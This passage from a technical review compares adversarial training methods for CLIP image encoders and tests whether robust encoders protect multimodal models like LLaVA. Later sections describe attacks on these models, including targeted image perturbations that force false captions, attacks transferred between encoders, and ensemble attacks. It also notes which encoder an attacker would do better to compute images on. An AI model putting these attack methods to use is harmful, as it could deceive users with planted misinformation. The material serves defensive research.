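where the distance is FARE's and ℓ is the image half of CLIP's contrastive loss, computed over a batch of 128 images and their captions. The weight λ is 10. The attack tries to raise both parts together, and it lowers the image's similarity to its caption to 0.091, less than half the 0.203 that TeCoA's attack leaves.

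The paper reports these results for ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet at 4/255 and tested with AutoAttack at the same budget. The zero-shot averages cover 16 datasets:

| Method | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, robust | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 43.1% | 23.6% | 30.1% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
| FARE's distance and class names | 49.7% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
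| FARE's distance and captions (QT-AFT) | 51.6% | 25.8% | 19.6% |

Adding class names to FARE's distance helps mostly on ImageNet. Adding captions does not help on ImageNet but raises zero-shot robustness by 3.4 points and clean accuracy by 1.3. This is the expected result if class names cause part of the overfitting. With 1,000 images per dataset, the 3.4-point gain is well outside the sampling error.

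QT-AFT's gain in robustness is smaller on the larger ViT-L/14. It averages 57.2% on clean images from 12 datasets, 2.6 points more than FARE, but 24.7% under attack, 0.9 points less than FARE. The deficit comes from the two-class tumour dataset, on which FARE scores 48.0% both with and without an attack, consistent with giving every image the same answer. Without that dataset, QT-AFT averages 24.3% under attack and FARE averages 23.5%.

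It is harder to say which words matter. With the full captions, ViT-B/16 reached 25.8% accuracy under attack. Removing the nouns lowered this to 23.2%, shuffling the words to 24.0%, and removing adjectives and adverbs to 24.3%. The paper concludes that descriptive words add robustness beyond the names of objects. However, captions reduced to their nouns, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%, nearly the same as the full captions. Differences of about a point between these versions may reflect chance in training and testing. The clearest effect was on a dataset of textures, with classes such as "striped", where removing the nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%.

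Good captions help, but they don't have to come from the best model available. An encoder trained on shorter captions from a smaller captioning model still reached 24.7% robust accuracy.

### Fine-tuning the way CLIP was trained

Xing and colleagues fine-tune CLIP without a labelled dataset. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's original training with adversarial images. They sampled one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, because OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. They freeze the text encoder and use CLIP's contrastive loss in both directions, image to text and text to image, over batches of 256 pairs.

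This also changes the attack. In TeCoA, each image's perturbation depends only on that image and the fixed class descriptions. In AdvFLYP, the text-to-image half of the loss compares each caption with all 256 images in the batch, so changing one image affects every caption's loss. PGD therefore optimises all the perturbations together.

Web captions are noisy, and attacks based on them can push an embedding far in an unhelpful direction. The full version of AdvFLYP therefore adds two penalties during fine-tuning. One compares probabilities, as PMG-AFT does, but over the captions in the batch instead of a list of classes. The other penalises the distance between an adversarial image's embedding, scaled to length 1, and both the original CLIP's embedding of that adversarial image and the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of the clean image. Comparing probabilities raised robust accuracy under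 AutoAttack by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4. Comparing embeddings raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and left robustness unchanged.

For the main comparison, Xing and colleagues retrained the other methods on ImageNet. All the encoders are ViT-B/32, with training and test budgets of 1/255, and the averages cover 14 datasets:

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
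| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

The full version of AdvFLYP beats TeCoA by 4.5 points on clean images and by 5.6 under AutoAttack, a slightly larger lead than under PGD. FARE keeps more clean accuracy but is far less robust here, in line with its weaker results at small training budgets. On a sample of ImageNet images, an attack rotated the original CLIP's embeddings by about 34 degrees on average, compared with less than six degrees for the full AdvFLYP.

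Xing and colleagues credit these gains to following CLIP's pretraining in both data and loss. Their additional experiments separate the two. Using the two-way contrastive loss with ordinary class descriptions on ImageNet gave 31.2% under AutoAttack, a point less than TeCoA, so the form of the loss does not help by itself. They then had a multimodal language model write a caption for each ImageNet image and trained with both restraints, which raised robust accuracy to 36.9%, 3.0 points above PMG-AFT. Moving from captioned ImageNet to web pairs added only 0.8 points more. Most of the improvement over PMG-AFT therefore seems to come from having a separate text for each image, which agrees with the results of QT-AFT.

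The choice of images matters more on particular datasets. Fine-tuning on web image-text pairs instead of captioned ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 19.3% to 24.6% on car models and from 29.0% to 34.4% on scenes. It lowered robust accuracy from 65.0% to 59.9% on pet breeds, which are unusually numerous in ImageNet.

None of this produces an encoder that withstands attacks much larger than those it was trained on. At 2/255, the full AdvFLYP scored 20.4% under AutoAttack and TeCoA scored 16.6%. At 4/255, they scored 4.0% and 2.5%.

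*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, by Dong and colleagues, uses class labels rather than captions, but it also uses the hierarchy among the labels, in which "tabby cat" belongs under "cat" and "cat" under "animal".

### Which parts to train, and on how much data

Even if overfitting comes from changing CLIP too much, changing fewer weights does not necessarily help. Visual prompt tuning changes none of the encoder's weights, but with PMG-AFT's loss on Tiny-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues measured 36.0% clean and 22.7% robust accuracy for it, against 55.7% and 32.0% for full fine-tuning. Comparing the encoder's embeddings and predictions with the original CLIP's is a better way to judge what it has kept than counting the weights that changed.

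Fine-tuning the text encoder along with the image encoder does not help either. When Xing and colleagues tried it, AdvFLYP's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 33.9% under AutoAttack and from 55.8% to 53.8% on clean images. The attack changes only the image, so the text encoder never receives altered input.

The amount of training data affects accuracy more than most changes to the loss do. With 100,000 web pairs, the full AdvFLYP reached 31.8% under AutoAttack and 53.7% on clean images, which made it less robust than a TeCoA model trained on all of ImageNet. Training on one million pairs added 5.9 points of robust accuracy and 2.2 points of clean accuracy. Both kinds of accuracy rose steadily with the number of pairs, and Xing and colleagues stopped at one million to limit training time.

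## What does adversarial pretraining on web data add?

Adversarial pretraining attacks CLIP during its main training run, not in a short round of fine-tuning afterwards, so the image encoder learns from billions of adversarial images and their captions. ΔCLIP, an encoder trained this way, correctly classifies 60.0% of ImageNet images under adversarial attack at 4/255, without training on ImageNet's labels. In the same test, TeCoA⁴ scores 42.5% and FARE⁴ 35.4%. ΔCLIP is also larger and takes larger images, but these differences probably explain only a small part of its lead.

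### Why training at this scale was too expensive

Each PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass, so training with k attack steps per image takes about k + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. With ten steps, OpenAI's run would have needed about 141 billion passes instead of 12.8 billion. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Before that paper, adversarial training had mostly been used with small datasets and with models of at most 200 million parameters.

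AdvXL reduces the compute needed for adversarial training by splitting it into two stages. The long first stage uses small images and a weak attack, by default 112 by 112 pixels and one PGD step. The short second stage uses 224 by 224 pixels and three steps. Halving the width and height of an image leaves a quarter as many patches, and using one attack step instead of three halves the number of passes through the model.

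To find the cheapest way to shorten the input, they trained a ViT-B/16 classifier on ImageNet with several versions of the first stage, each followed by the same second stage. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD:

| Input in the first stage | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
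| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One block with 25% of the patches | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| A random 25% of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the image to 112 pixels cuts compute by three quarters and lowers robustness by two points. Masking patches saves as much compute but lowers robustness more, presumably because a shrunken image still shows the whole scene.

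In this test, weakening the first-stage attack from three PGD steps to one left robust accuracy at 52.5% and raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points. The number of steps matters more in the second stage, where using one instead of three lowered robust accuracy to 50.6%.

The second stage is essential, though. A model trained with only the low-compute first stage reached 39.3% robust accuracy, 13.2 points lower than with both stages. Using the extra compute for a longer first stage gave much worse results.

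### AdvXL: from one million images to one billion

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains the image encoder with CLIP's contrastive loss, using the frozen text encoder of an ordinary CLIP-style model. TeCoA also freezes the text encoder but uses the same 1,000 class descriptions throughout training, whereas AdvXL uses new captions in every batch. The size of the text encoder hardly affected robust accuracy, which was 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3% for the three sizes tested.

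After pretraining on web data, AdvXL trains on ImageNet. Its ImageNet results are therefore not zero-shot and can't be compared directly with those of ΔCLIP.

The researchers increased the model size, the variety of images and the length of training in turn. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with 13 million images in about 19,000 classes. DataComp-1B, like LAION-400M, consists of captioned web images, about 1.3 billion of them. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, the results under 20-step PGD are:

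| Encoder | Data added to ImageNet | First-stage samples | Relative compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 11.4 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
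| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16.2 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 17.6 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77.2 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, replacing ViT-L with the larger ViT-H more than triples the compute and adds only 0.2 points of robustness. Training ViT-L on more varied images adds 1.4 points without extra compute, and training it longer on them adds another 2.2. The larger encoder helps more when there is more data, beating ViT-L by 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K. The last row changes several things at once, so it doesn't show how much DataComp-1B contributed by itself. The researchers saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

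Scale also changed which architecture was more robust. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, led a vision transformer by 1.7 points when both were base-sized and trained on ImageNet, but the transformer led by 3.7 points when both were large and trained on LAION-400M.

The largest AdvXL model, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters. After a brief final stage at 336 pixels, the researchers tested it with the full AutoAttack suite on 5,000 ImageNet images. They measured the size of a perturbation in three ways:

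| Limit on the perturbation | Previous best | AdvXL ViT-H/14 | AdvXL ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (ℓ∞), 4/255 | 59.6% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| Straight-line length (ℓ2), 2 | 56.2% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1), 75 | 33.8% | 46.0% | 46.7% |

The ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits let an attacker concentrate the change in a few places. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 limit of 75 allows 75 values to move from one end of the scale to the other, whereas the ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each value at 4/255. AdvXL trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, yet its lead is even larger under the other two limits, so the extra robustness extends beyond the kind of attack used in training.

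ViT-g/14 took about 12 times as much compute as the previous best model under the ℓ∞ limit. The researchers estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without the low-compute first stage.

### How ΔCLIP is trained

AdvXL's released models are ImageNet classifiers, while ΔCLIP applies similar training to a model meant for zero-shot use. ΔCLIP comes from *Double Visual Defense*, whose lead author, Zeyu Wang, also led the work on AdvXL. Its image encoder, a ViT-H/14, trains on adversarial images from the start. As in AdvFLYP, the attacker raises CLIP's two-way contrastive loss by changing a batch of images to match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match them with the right ones. Wang and colleagues trained the text encoder beforehand on clean data and kept it frozen during adversarial training.

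The training images come from DataComp-1B. Half the captions are the original web text, and the other half are synthetic captions from Recap-DataComp-1B, a version of the dataset in which a model recaptioned the images. Web captions are often vague or unrelated to the image, and the synthetic ones give the encoder fuller descriptions to match. This fits the results of QT-AFT and AdvFLYP, where a separate caption for each image helped more than class names.

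Wang and colleagues also added a captioning loss from an earlier model, CoCa. It trains the model to predict each caption word by word from the image:

L(caption) = −Σ log P(word i | earlier words, image)

The contrastive loss only requires the encoder to distinguish an image's caption from the others in the batch, so the encoder may ignore details that aren't needed to tell them apart. The captioning loss requires more of these details because the model must predict every word of the caption. In early experiments, the captioning loss improved both clean accuracy and robustness, but the paper does not report by how much.

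Training has three stages, the last at 336 pixels to match LLaVA-1.5's input size:

| Stage | Image size | Patches | PGD steps | Budget | Samples | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 64 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 52% |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 256 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28% |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 576 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 20% |

The last column roughly estimates compute by multiplying samples by patches and by the number of passes, which is one more than the number of PGD steps. It leaves out the text side and ignores that attention compute grows faster than the number of patches. By this estimate, the first stage covers 89% of the samples with about half the compute. Running all 5.76 billion samples at 336 pixels with four attack steps would have taken nearly nine times as much compute as the staged schedule. Even in the staged schedule, the attacks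 account for more than two thirds of the compute.

### Zero-shot results

Wang and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with encoders based on OpenAI's CLIP, using two 100-step APGD attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. They drew their own random sample, so the TeCoA and FARE figures differ slightly from those in *Robust CLIP*. In this table, the OpenAI model is the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14, and the last row averages the nine datasets that aren't variants of ImageNet or collections of the same everyday objects:

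| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, 4/255 | TeCoA⁴, 4/255 | FARE⁴, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.8% | 60.0% | 42.5% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1% | 91.3% | 81.5% | 41.9% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 46.1% | 21.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 63.3% | 42.9% | 13.1% | 9.7% |
| Cars | 79.4% | 91.7% | 88.0% | 8.5% | 12.7% |
| Flowers | 78.2% | 77.0% | 66.8% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
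| Aircraft | 33.3% | 40.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Pets | 93.6% | 92.1% | 78.6% | 55.2% | 50.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 61.4% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Average of nine other datasets | 72.7% | 73.0% | 56.3% | 23.3% | 23.8% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP leads TeCoA⁴ by 17.5 points, even though TeCoA was trained on ImageNet's images and class names. The lead is much larger on the nine other datasets, where ΔCLIP is more than twice as accurate under attack as either fine-tuned model and its average clean accuracy matches that of OpenAI's CLIP. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet because its images lack variety.

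The difference is clearest on cars. FARE⁴'s accuracy falls from 63.8% on clean car pictures to 12.7% on attacked ones, while ΔCLIP's falls only from 91.7% to 88.0%. Part of this difference must come from the training data. An ordinary OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M scores 89.6% on clean car pictures, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's model of the same size and resolution, so public web data seem to be good for learning to recognise car models. That explains ΔCLIP's high clean score, but not why its accuracy drops so little under attack.

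Satellite pictures are the exception. On these, ΔCLIP scores 5.0% under attack, half of what guessing among the ten classes would give, and its clean accuracy is far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Such pictures are probably rare on the web, and training on billions of web images did not help with them.

ΔCLIP also does well at retrieval on clean images, finding the right image for a COCO caption 49.2% of the time, compared with 37.1% for OpenAI's 336-pixel model and 34.2% for FARE⁴. The ordinary OpenCLIP model reaches 43.0%, so the training data probably account for much of that gain too. Wang and colleagues did not test retrieval under attack.

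### How much of the gain comes from adversarial pretraining?

ΔCLIP differs from FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ in several ways besides when the attacks begin. It uses a ViT-H/14 encoder instead of ViT-L/14 and takes 336-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones. It was also trained on different images and captions, with an extra loss, and finished at an attack budget of 8/255. The paper has no experiment that changes these one at a time, but other results give some idea of how much they matter.

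Encoder size explains little of ΔCLIP's advantage over FARE in robustness. *Robustness in Both Domains* applied FARE to three encoder sizes at a budget of 2/255 and attacked them at the same budget. Robust accuracy on ImageNet was 47.6% for ViT-L/14, 48.4% for ViT-H/14, and only 41.8% for the still larger ViT-g/14, possibly because of a smaller training batch. ΔCLIP is the same size as ViT-H/14 and scores 60.0% at 4/255, which is 11.6 points higher against an attack twice as large. FARE's ViT-H/14 is two points better on clean images.

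The effect of resolution is harder to isolate. AdvXL's ViT-H/14 scored 68.2% under PGD before its brief 336-pixel stage and 69.8% under AutoAttack after it. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so the stage seems to have raised robust accuracy by at least a point or two. Some of that gain could come from the extra training rather than the higher resolution.

The larger budget in the last stage may also have helped. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests at 2/255, doubling the training budget raised FARE's robust accuracy on ImageNet by about six points but lowered TeCoA's by about two. A generous guess is that size, resolution and budget together account for about ten points on ImageNet, which would leave a substantial part of the lead over both models unexplained. They explain even less of the lead on cars or flowers, where ΔCLIP is ahead by more than 50 points.

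That leaves the data and the amount of adversarial training, which AdvXL's results suggest matter most. Results from the fine-tuning method AdvFLYP suggest the same on a much smaller scale. With 100,000 web pairs and attacks of 1/255, Xing and colleagues measured 33.6% robust accuracy for ViT-B/16, only 1.8 points more than for ViT-B/32, which cuts images into larger patches. Using ten times as many pairs had added 5.9 points.

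Malik and colleagues compared several robust encoders by fitting a linear map from each one's output to CLIP's embedding space:

φ(CLIP)(x) ≈ W · φ(robust)(x)

They trained only W, then tested zero-shot classification with the mapped embeddings under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255. AdvXL's two large encoders did well across a range of datasets, while encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, including a large ConvNeXt as well as small models, did much worse. AdvXL's encoders also ended their training on ImageNet, so the benefit of the web data evidently survived that stage. Inside LLaVA, an encoder pretrained on web data also beat a FARE⁴ encoder of the same size and resolution.

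It is unclear whether the attacks must be present from the start of pretraining. AdvFLYP was still improving at one million pairs, while ΔCLIP's training covered 5.76 billion samples. An ordinary CLIP fine-tuned on billions of adversarial web images might do as well as ΔCLIP, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. They also did not fine-tune an ordinary encoder trained on DataComp-1B on ImageNet with FARE or TeCoA, which would have shown how much the ordinary training data contribute. The evidence for large-scale adversarial training on varied captioned images is stronger than the evidence for starting from scratch.

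The choice of baseline also makes ΔCLIP's loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is. Its 74.8% on ImageNet is only 1.8 points below OpenAI's 336-pixel model, but an ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B reaches 79.2%, according to a table of OpenCLIP models at Ecosyste.ms. That model is smaller than ΔCLIP and takes smaller images, though it trained on 13 billion samples, more than twice as many as ΔCLIP. A fair estimate of the loss is therefore at least four points.

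### Compute costs and public weights

Training ΔCLIP took about four days on a TPU v4-512 pod, which has 256 of Google's chips, for a total of roughly 1,000 chip-days. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports about six days on four A100 GPUs, or 24 GPU-days, to fine-tune a ViT-L/14 on ImageNet. The hardware and encoders differ, but pretraining clearly needs tens of times as much computing. Fine-tuning with captions also requires generating the captions, which took two GPUs about ten days with the larger captioning model, nearly as much GPU time as the fine-tuning itself.

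Ordinary CLIP training has become much cheaper, which makes it more affordable to add attacks during training. The model page for *ViT-H-14-CLIPA-336-laion2B*, from the UCSC-VLAA research group at UC Santa Cruz, cites a 2023 paper on CLIPA-v2 that reached 81.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet within a $10,000 budget. AdvXL and ΔCLIP borrow their staged training from this line of work. If the attacks triple or quadruple the compute, a robust encoder of this kind would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Many university groups can't afford that, but it is a small expense for a company that trains its own multimodal models.

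Most users won't need to do this training themselves, because the weights are public. The AdvXL code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, has the ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 models whose training finished on ImageNet, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The ΔCLIP encoder from the paper is on Hugging Face as *delta_clip_h14_336*, under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use with attribution.

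A smaller ΔCLIP is available on Hugging Face as *delta_clip_l14_224*, under the same licence. It has the same encoder size and resolution as FARE⁴, so testing the two side by side would remove two of the main doubts about the published comparison. Its model page lists no accuracy figures and uses the larger model's description. Other researchers have begun to use the smaller encoder. For example, *Beyond False Stability* (2026), a study of test-time defences, includes it alongside FARE⁴.

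Researchers can also generate more training images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this for ImageNet classifiers in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, after earlier attempts with synthetic images had brought only limited gains. The training loss began to oscillate and the models then overfitted to the attacks seen in training, so Wu, Huang and colleagues also had to change the training strategy.

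## Does a robust encoder protect a multimodal language model?

Replacing CLIP's image encoder with FARE⁴ in an already trained LLaVA model stops attackers from making the model output a sentence of their choice, as long as no pixel value changes by more than 4/255. Attackers can still make it misdescribe many pictures within that limit. Encoders adversarially pretrained on web data resist attacks much better, but the connector and the language model need training to work with them.

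### Changing only the encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, and OpenFlamingo, with 9 billion, after replacing CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder with TeCoA or FARE and leaving every other weight unchanged. The table gives LLaVA's CIDEr scores for captions of COCO images and its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, under their two-stage attack.

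| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA² | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE² | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

With FARE⁴, LLaVA keeps 56% of its clean captioning score under attack at 2/255 and 40% at 4/255. Its captions score higher than with either TeCoA model, both with and without an attack. On VQAv2, TeCoA⁴ is about a point ahead under attack, but that difference is well within the sampling error for 500 test images.

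Captioning scores are probably better evidence than VQAv2 accuracy that the model still gets useful information from the image. Many VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model with useless visual input will often guess correctly. When Malik and colleagues ran a single APGD attack on undefended LLaVA, its VQAv2 accuracy was still 28.4% at 4/255 and 26.3% at 8/255, although its captions were almost worthless. Their stronger ensemble attack reduced VQAv2 accuracy at 8/255 to zero. Part of the 30% that the robust encoders retain may also come from guessing.

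OpenFlamingo shows the same pattern with lower scores. With FARE⁴, its COCO score falls from 74.1 on clean images to 30.9 under attack at 2/255 and 22.8 at 4/255, while the undefended model falls from 79.7 to 1.5 and 1.1. Reading text inside an image is harder to protect. On TextVQA, which tests this, LLaVA with FARE⁴ drops from 27.6% to 10.9% at 4/255.

Replacing the encoder with a robust one therefore makes the language model more robust too, even though FARE's training never involved a language model or the patch vectors that LLaVA uses. But the model still loses 60% of its captioning score under attack, so it is not safe to rely on. In one example from Malik and colleagues, LLaVA with FARE⁴ correctly described a piece of cake, but after an attack at 4/255 it called the cake a burrito on a white napkin.

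### Forcing a chosen sentence

To defraud users, an attacker needs the model to output something specific, such as a link to a phishing site. Schlarmann and colleagues also ran their six targeted attacks against the robust encoders, using 25 images for each attack. For the target "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", they chose stock photographs of patients and syringes so that the false caption would seem to fit. Another target was advice to sell stocks because markets were crashing.

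The 10,000-iteration attacks that always worked on the original CLIP encoder failed against all four robust encoders at 2/255. At 4/255, five of the 150 attempts succeeded against TeCoA², three against FARE², and none against the two encoders trained at 4/255.

These attacks are easier to resist than attacks that only aim to spoil a caption. A caption is spoilt if the patch vectors move in almost any direction that changes the description. To get an exact sentence, the attacker has to raise the probability

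P(sentence) = Π P(token t | earlier tokens, image)

which is a product over all the tokens. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, the whole sentence has less than one chance in a thousand. A robust encoder limits how far the patch vectors can move, and few of the places still within reach make every token likely.

An attack that fails to produce its target can still make the caption worse. Wang and colleagues, who trained ΔCLIP, repeated the test with the same six targets, 10 COCO images per target and 5,000 iterations, and also scored the captions that LLaVA produced under attack. At 4/255, none of the 60 attempts against FARE⁴ produced the target, but the captions averaged only 80.4 CIDEr. With ΔCLIP as the encoder, they averaged 121.1, about as high as on clean images. At 8/255, FARE⁴'s average fell to 57.9. In one case, the target was "Sell your stocks" for a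 picture of a parked motorcycle, and LLaVA produced "A Sellwood sign is on the side of the road". This attempt counts as a complete failure in the success rate, though the target had clearly influenced the caption.

### Attack images made on another model

Attack images that transferred between undefended OpenFlamingo and LLaVA did almost no damage when Schlarmann and colleagues tested them on models with robust encoders. On images made using OpenFlamingo at 4/255, LLaVA scored 115.9 with FARE² and 108.8 with FARE⁴. Both scores are above the models' clean scores, which is possible because the clean scores cover the full dataset and the attacks only a sample of 500 images. FARE² does best in this test because the transferred attacks hardly affect any of the robust encoders and it produces the best clean captions among them.

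This protection depends on the attacker using a different encoder from the one in the system. FARE's weights are public, so an attacker who suspects that a system uses FARE can compute the adversarial images on FARE. Malik and colleagues tested more combinations, using four versions of LLaVA that start from the same language model but have different encoders. The table shows CIDEr scores on COCO for attacks at 8/255. Each row is the encoder used to make the images, and each column is the encoder under attack.

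| Images made on | CLIP | FARE⁴ | AdvXL ViT-H/14 | AdvXL ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126 | 117 | 108 | 110 |
| CLIP | 2 | 114 | 108 | 110 |
| FARE⁴ | 45 | 19 | 105 | 105 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 112 | 97 | 44 | 95 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 114 | 100 | 93 | 47 |

Attacks did far more damage to the encoder they were made on than to any other, even though all four systems used the same language model. Attacks transferred well between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which use different language models but the same encoder. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that transfer depends mainly on the encoder.

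The table shows attacks transferring readily from FARE⁴ to CLIP but not the other way, so it only partly supports Malik and colleagues' conclusion that attacks transfer readily within the CLIP family. Images made on FARE⁴ cut the undefended model's score from 126 to 45, while images made on CLIP barely affect FARE⁴. A likely reason is that many weak patterns can fool CLIP, but FARE has learned to ignore them. A perturbation that fools FARE has to change features that both encoders rely on, since FARE's training kept it close to CLIP. An attacker who doesn't know which of the two a system uses would therefore do better to compute the images on FARE.

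Attackers can also optimise one image against several encoders at once. Malik and colleagues did this with five networks (three sizes of CLIP-style vision transformer, a ConvNeXt and SigLIP) at a budget of 16/255, following the MultiTrust benchmark. They asked LLaVA to describe 100 such images and had GPT-4 judge whether it had named the main object. The encoders pretrained on web data scored 10 to 12 points higher than the nearest robust alternative. With only 100 images, chance can move each accuracy by up to about 10 points, so this is weaker evidence than the white-box tests.

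### Choosing an encoder that does not imitate CLIP

Malik and colleagues argue that plug-in replacement limits how robust an encoder can become, because the new encoder's vectors have to stay close to CLIP's. They dropped this requirement and retrained LLaVA-1.5 with each candidate encoder, using LLaVA's standard two-stage recipe and unaltered images. They fine-tuned the language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

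Building a new LLaVA for every candidate is expensive, so they first used their linear map into CLIP's embedding space as a cheap test of which encoders would suit a language model. For a robust encoder φᵣ and CLIP's image encoder φ, they fit the matrix W by minimising the average of

L(W) = 1 − cos( φ(x), W φᵣ(x) )

over a set of images, for six passes, with both encoders frozen. (The formula in the main text uses cosine similarity, but the pseudocode in the appendix uses squared distance.)

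The map from a ViT-H/14's 1,280 output values to CLIP's 768 has only about a million weights, so it can rearrange the information in the encoder's output but can't add any. LLaVA's connector has the same limit, so the test might be informative. Good zero-shot accuracy after mapping means the encoder has kept much of what CLIP's descriptions refer to, in a form a simple connector can use.

The two AdvXL encoders did better in the alignment test than one trained on ImageNet alone, and the LLaVA models rebuilt with them also did better. This is limited evidence of the test's predictive power, because Malik and colleagues built LLaVA models around only three robust encoders from the test, and the weakest, a ViT-B/16, is also much smaller than the other two. The test can evidently identify a poor encoder, but it is unknown whether it can rank several good ones.

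### Results at 8/255

The next table shows the rebuilt models' average scores under the strongest attack, the two-stage ensemble at 8/255. The captioning score is the mean CIDEr on COCO and Flickr30k, and the question answering score is the mean accuracy on four datasets. The AdvXLCLIP-L encoder is the same size as CLIP ViT-L/14 and was adversarially pretrained on web image-text pairs, without a final stage on ImageNet.

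| Encoder in LLaVA | Captioning, clean | Captioning, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE⁴ | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
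| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L keeps 43% of its clean captioning score, while FARE⁴ keeps only 15%. AdvXLCLIP-L also does better than FARE⁴ on clean images. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H has slightly higher captioning averages, 100.0 on clean images and 44.2 under attack, and its clean average matches the undefended model's.

The lead varies by dataset. On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, FARE⁴ scores 23.9% under attack and AdvXLCLIP-L scores 23.0%. Many VizWiz questions can't be answered from the picture, and a model can say so without recognising anything in it, which may be why a better encoder doesn't help there.

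Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained LLaVA with ΔCLIP as its vision encoder. At 8/255, that model scored 76.4 on COCO and 41.1% on VQAv2, compared with 30.4 and 20.7% for LLaVA with FARE⁴. ΔCLIP is a larger encoder than FARE⁴, so the size-matched comparison by Malik and colleagues is fairer, but both groups found a large difference.

Malik and colleagues also tested their encoder in a version of OpenFlamingo, where it beat both CLIP and FARE⁴ on every task. That comparison averages clean and attacked scores together, so it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from robustness. In LLaVA, they compared it with AdPO, a method that fine-tunes the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean images and reject the outputs that attacks produce. AdPO improved on FARE⁴, but the ensemble attack still did similar damage to both.

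### Is it the retraining or the encoder?

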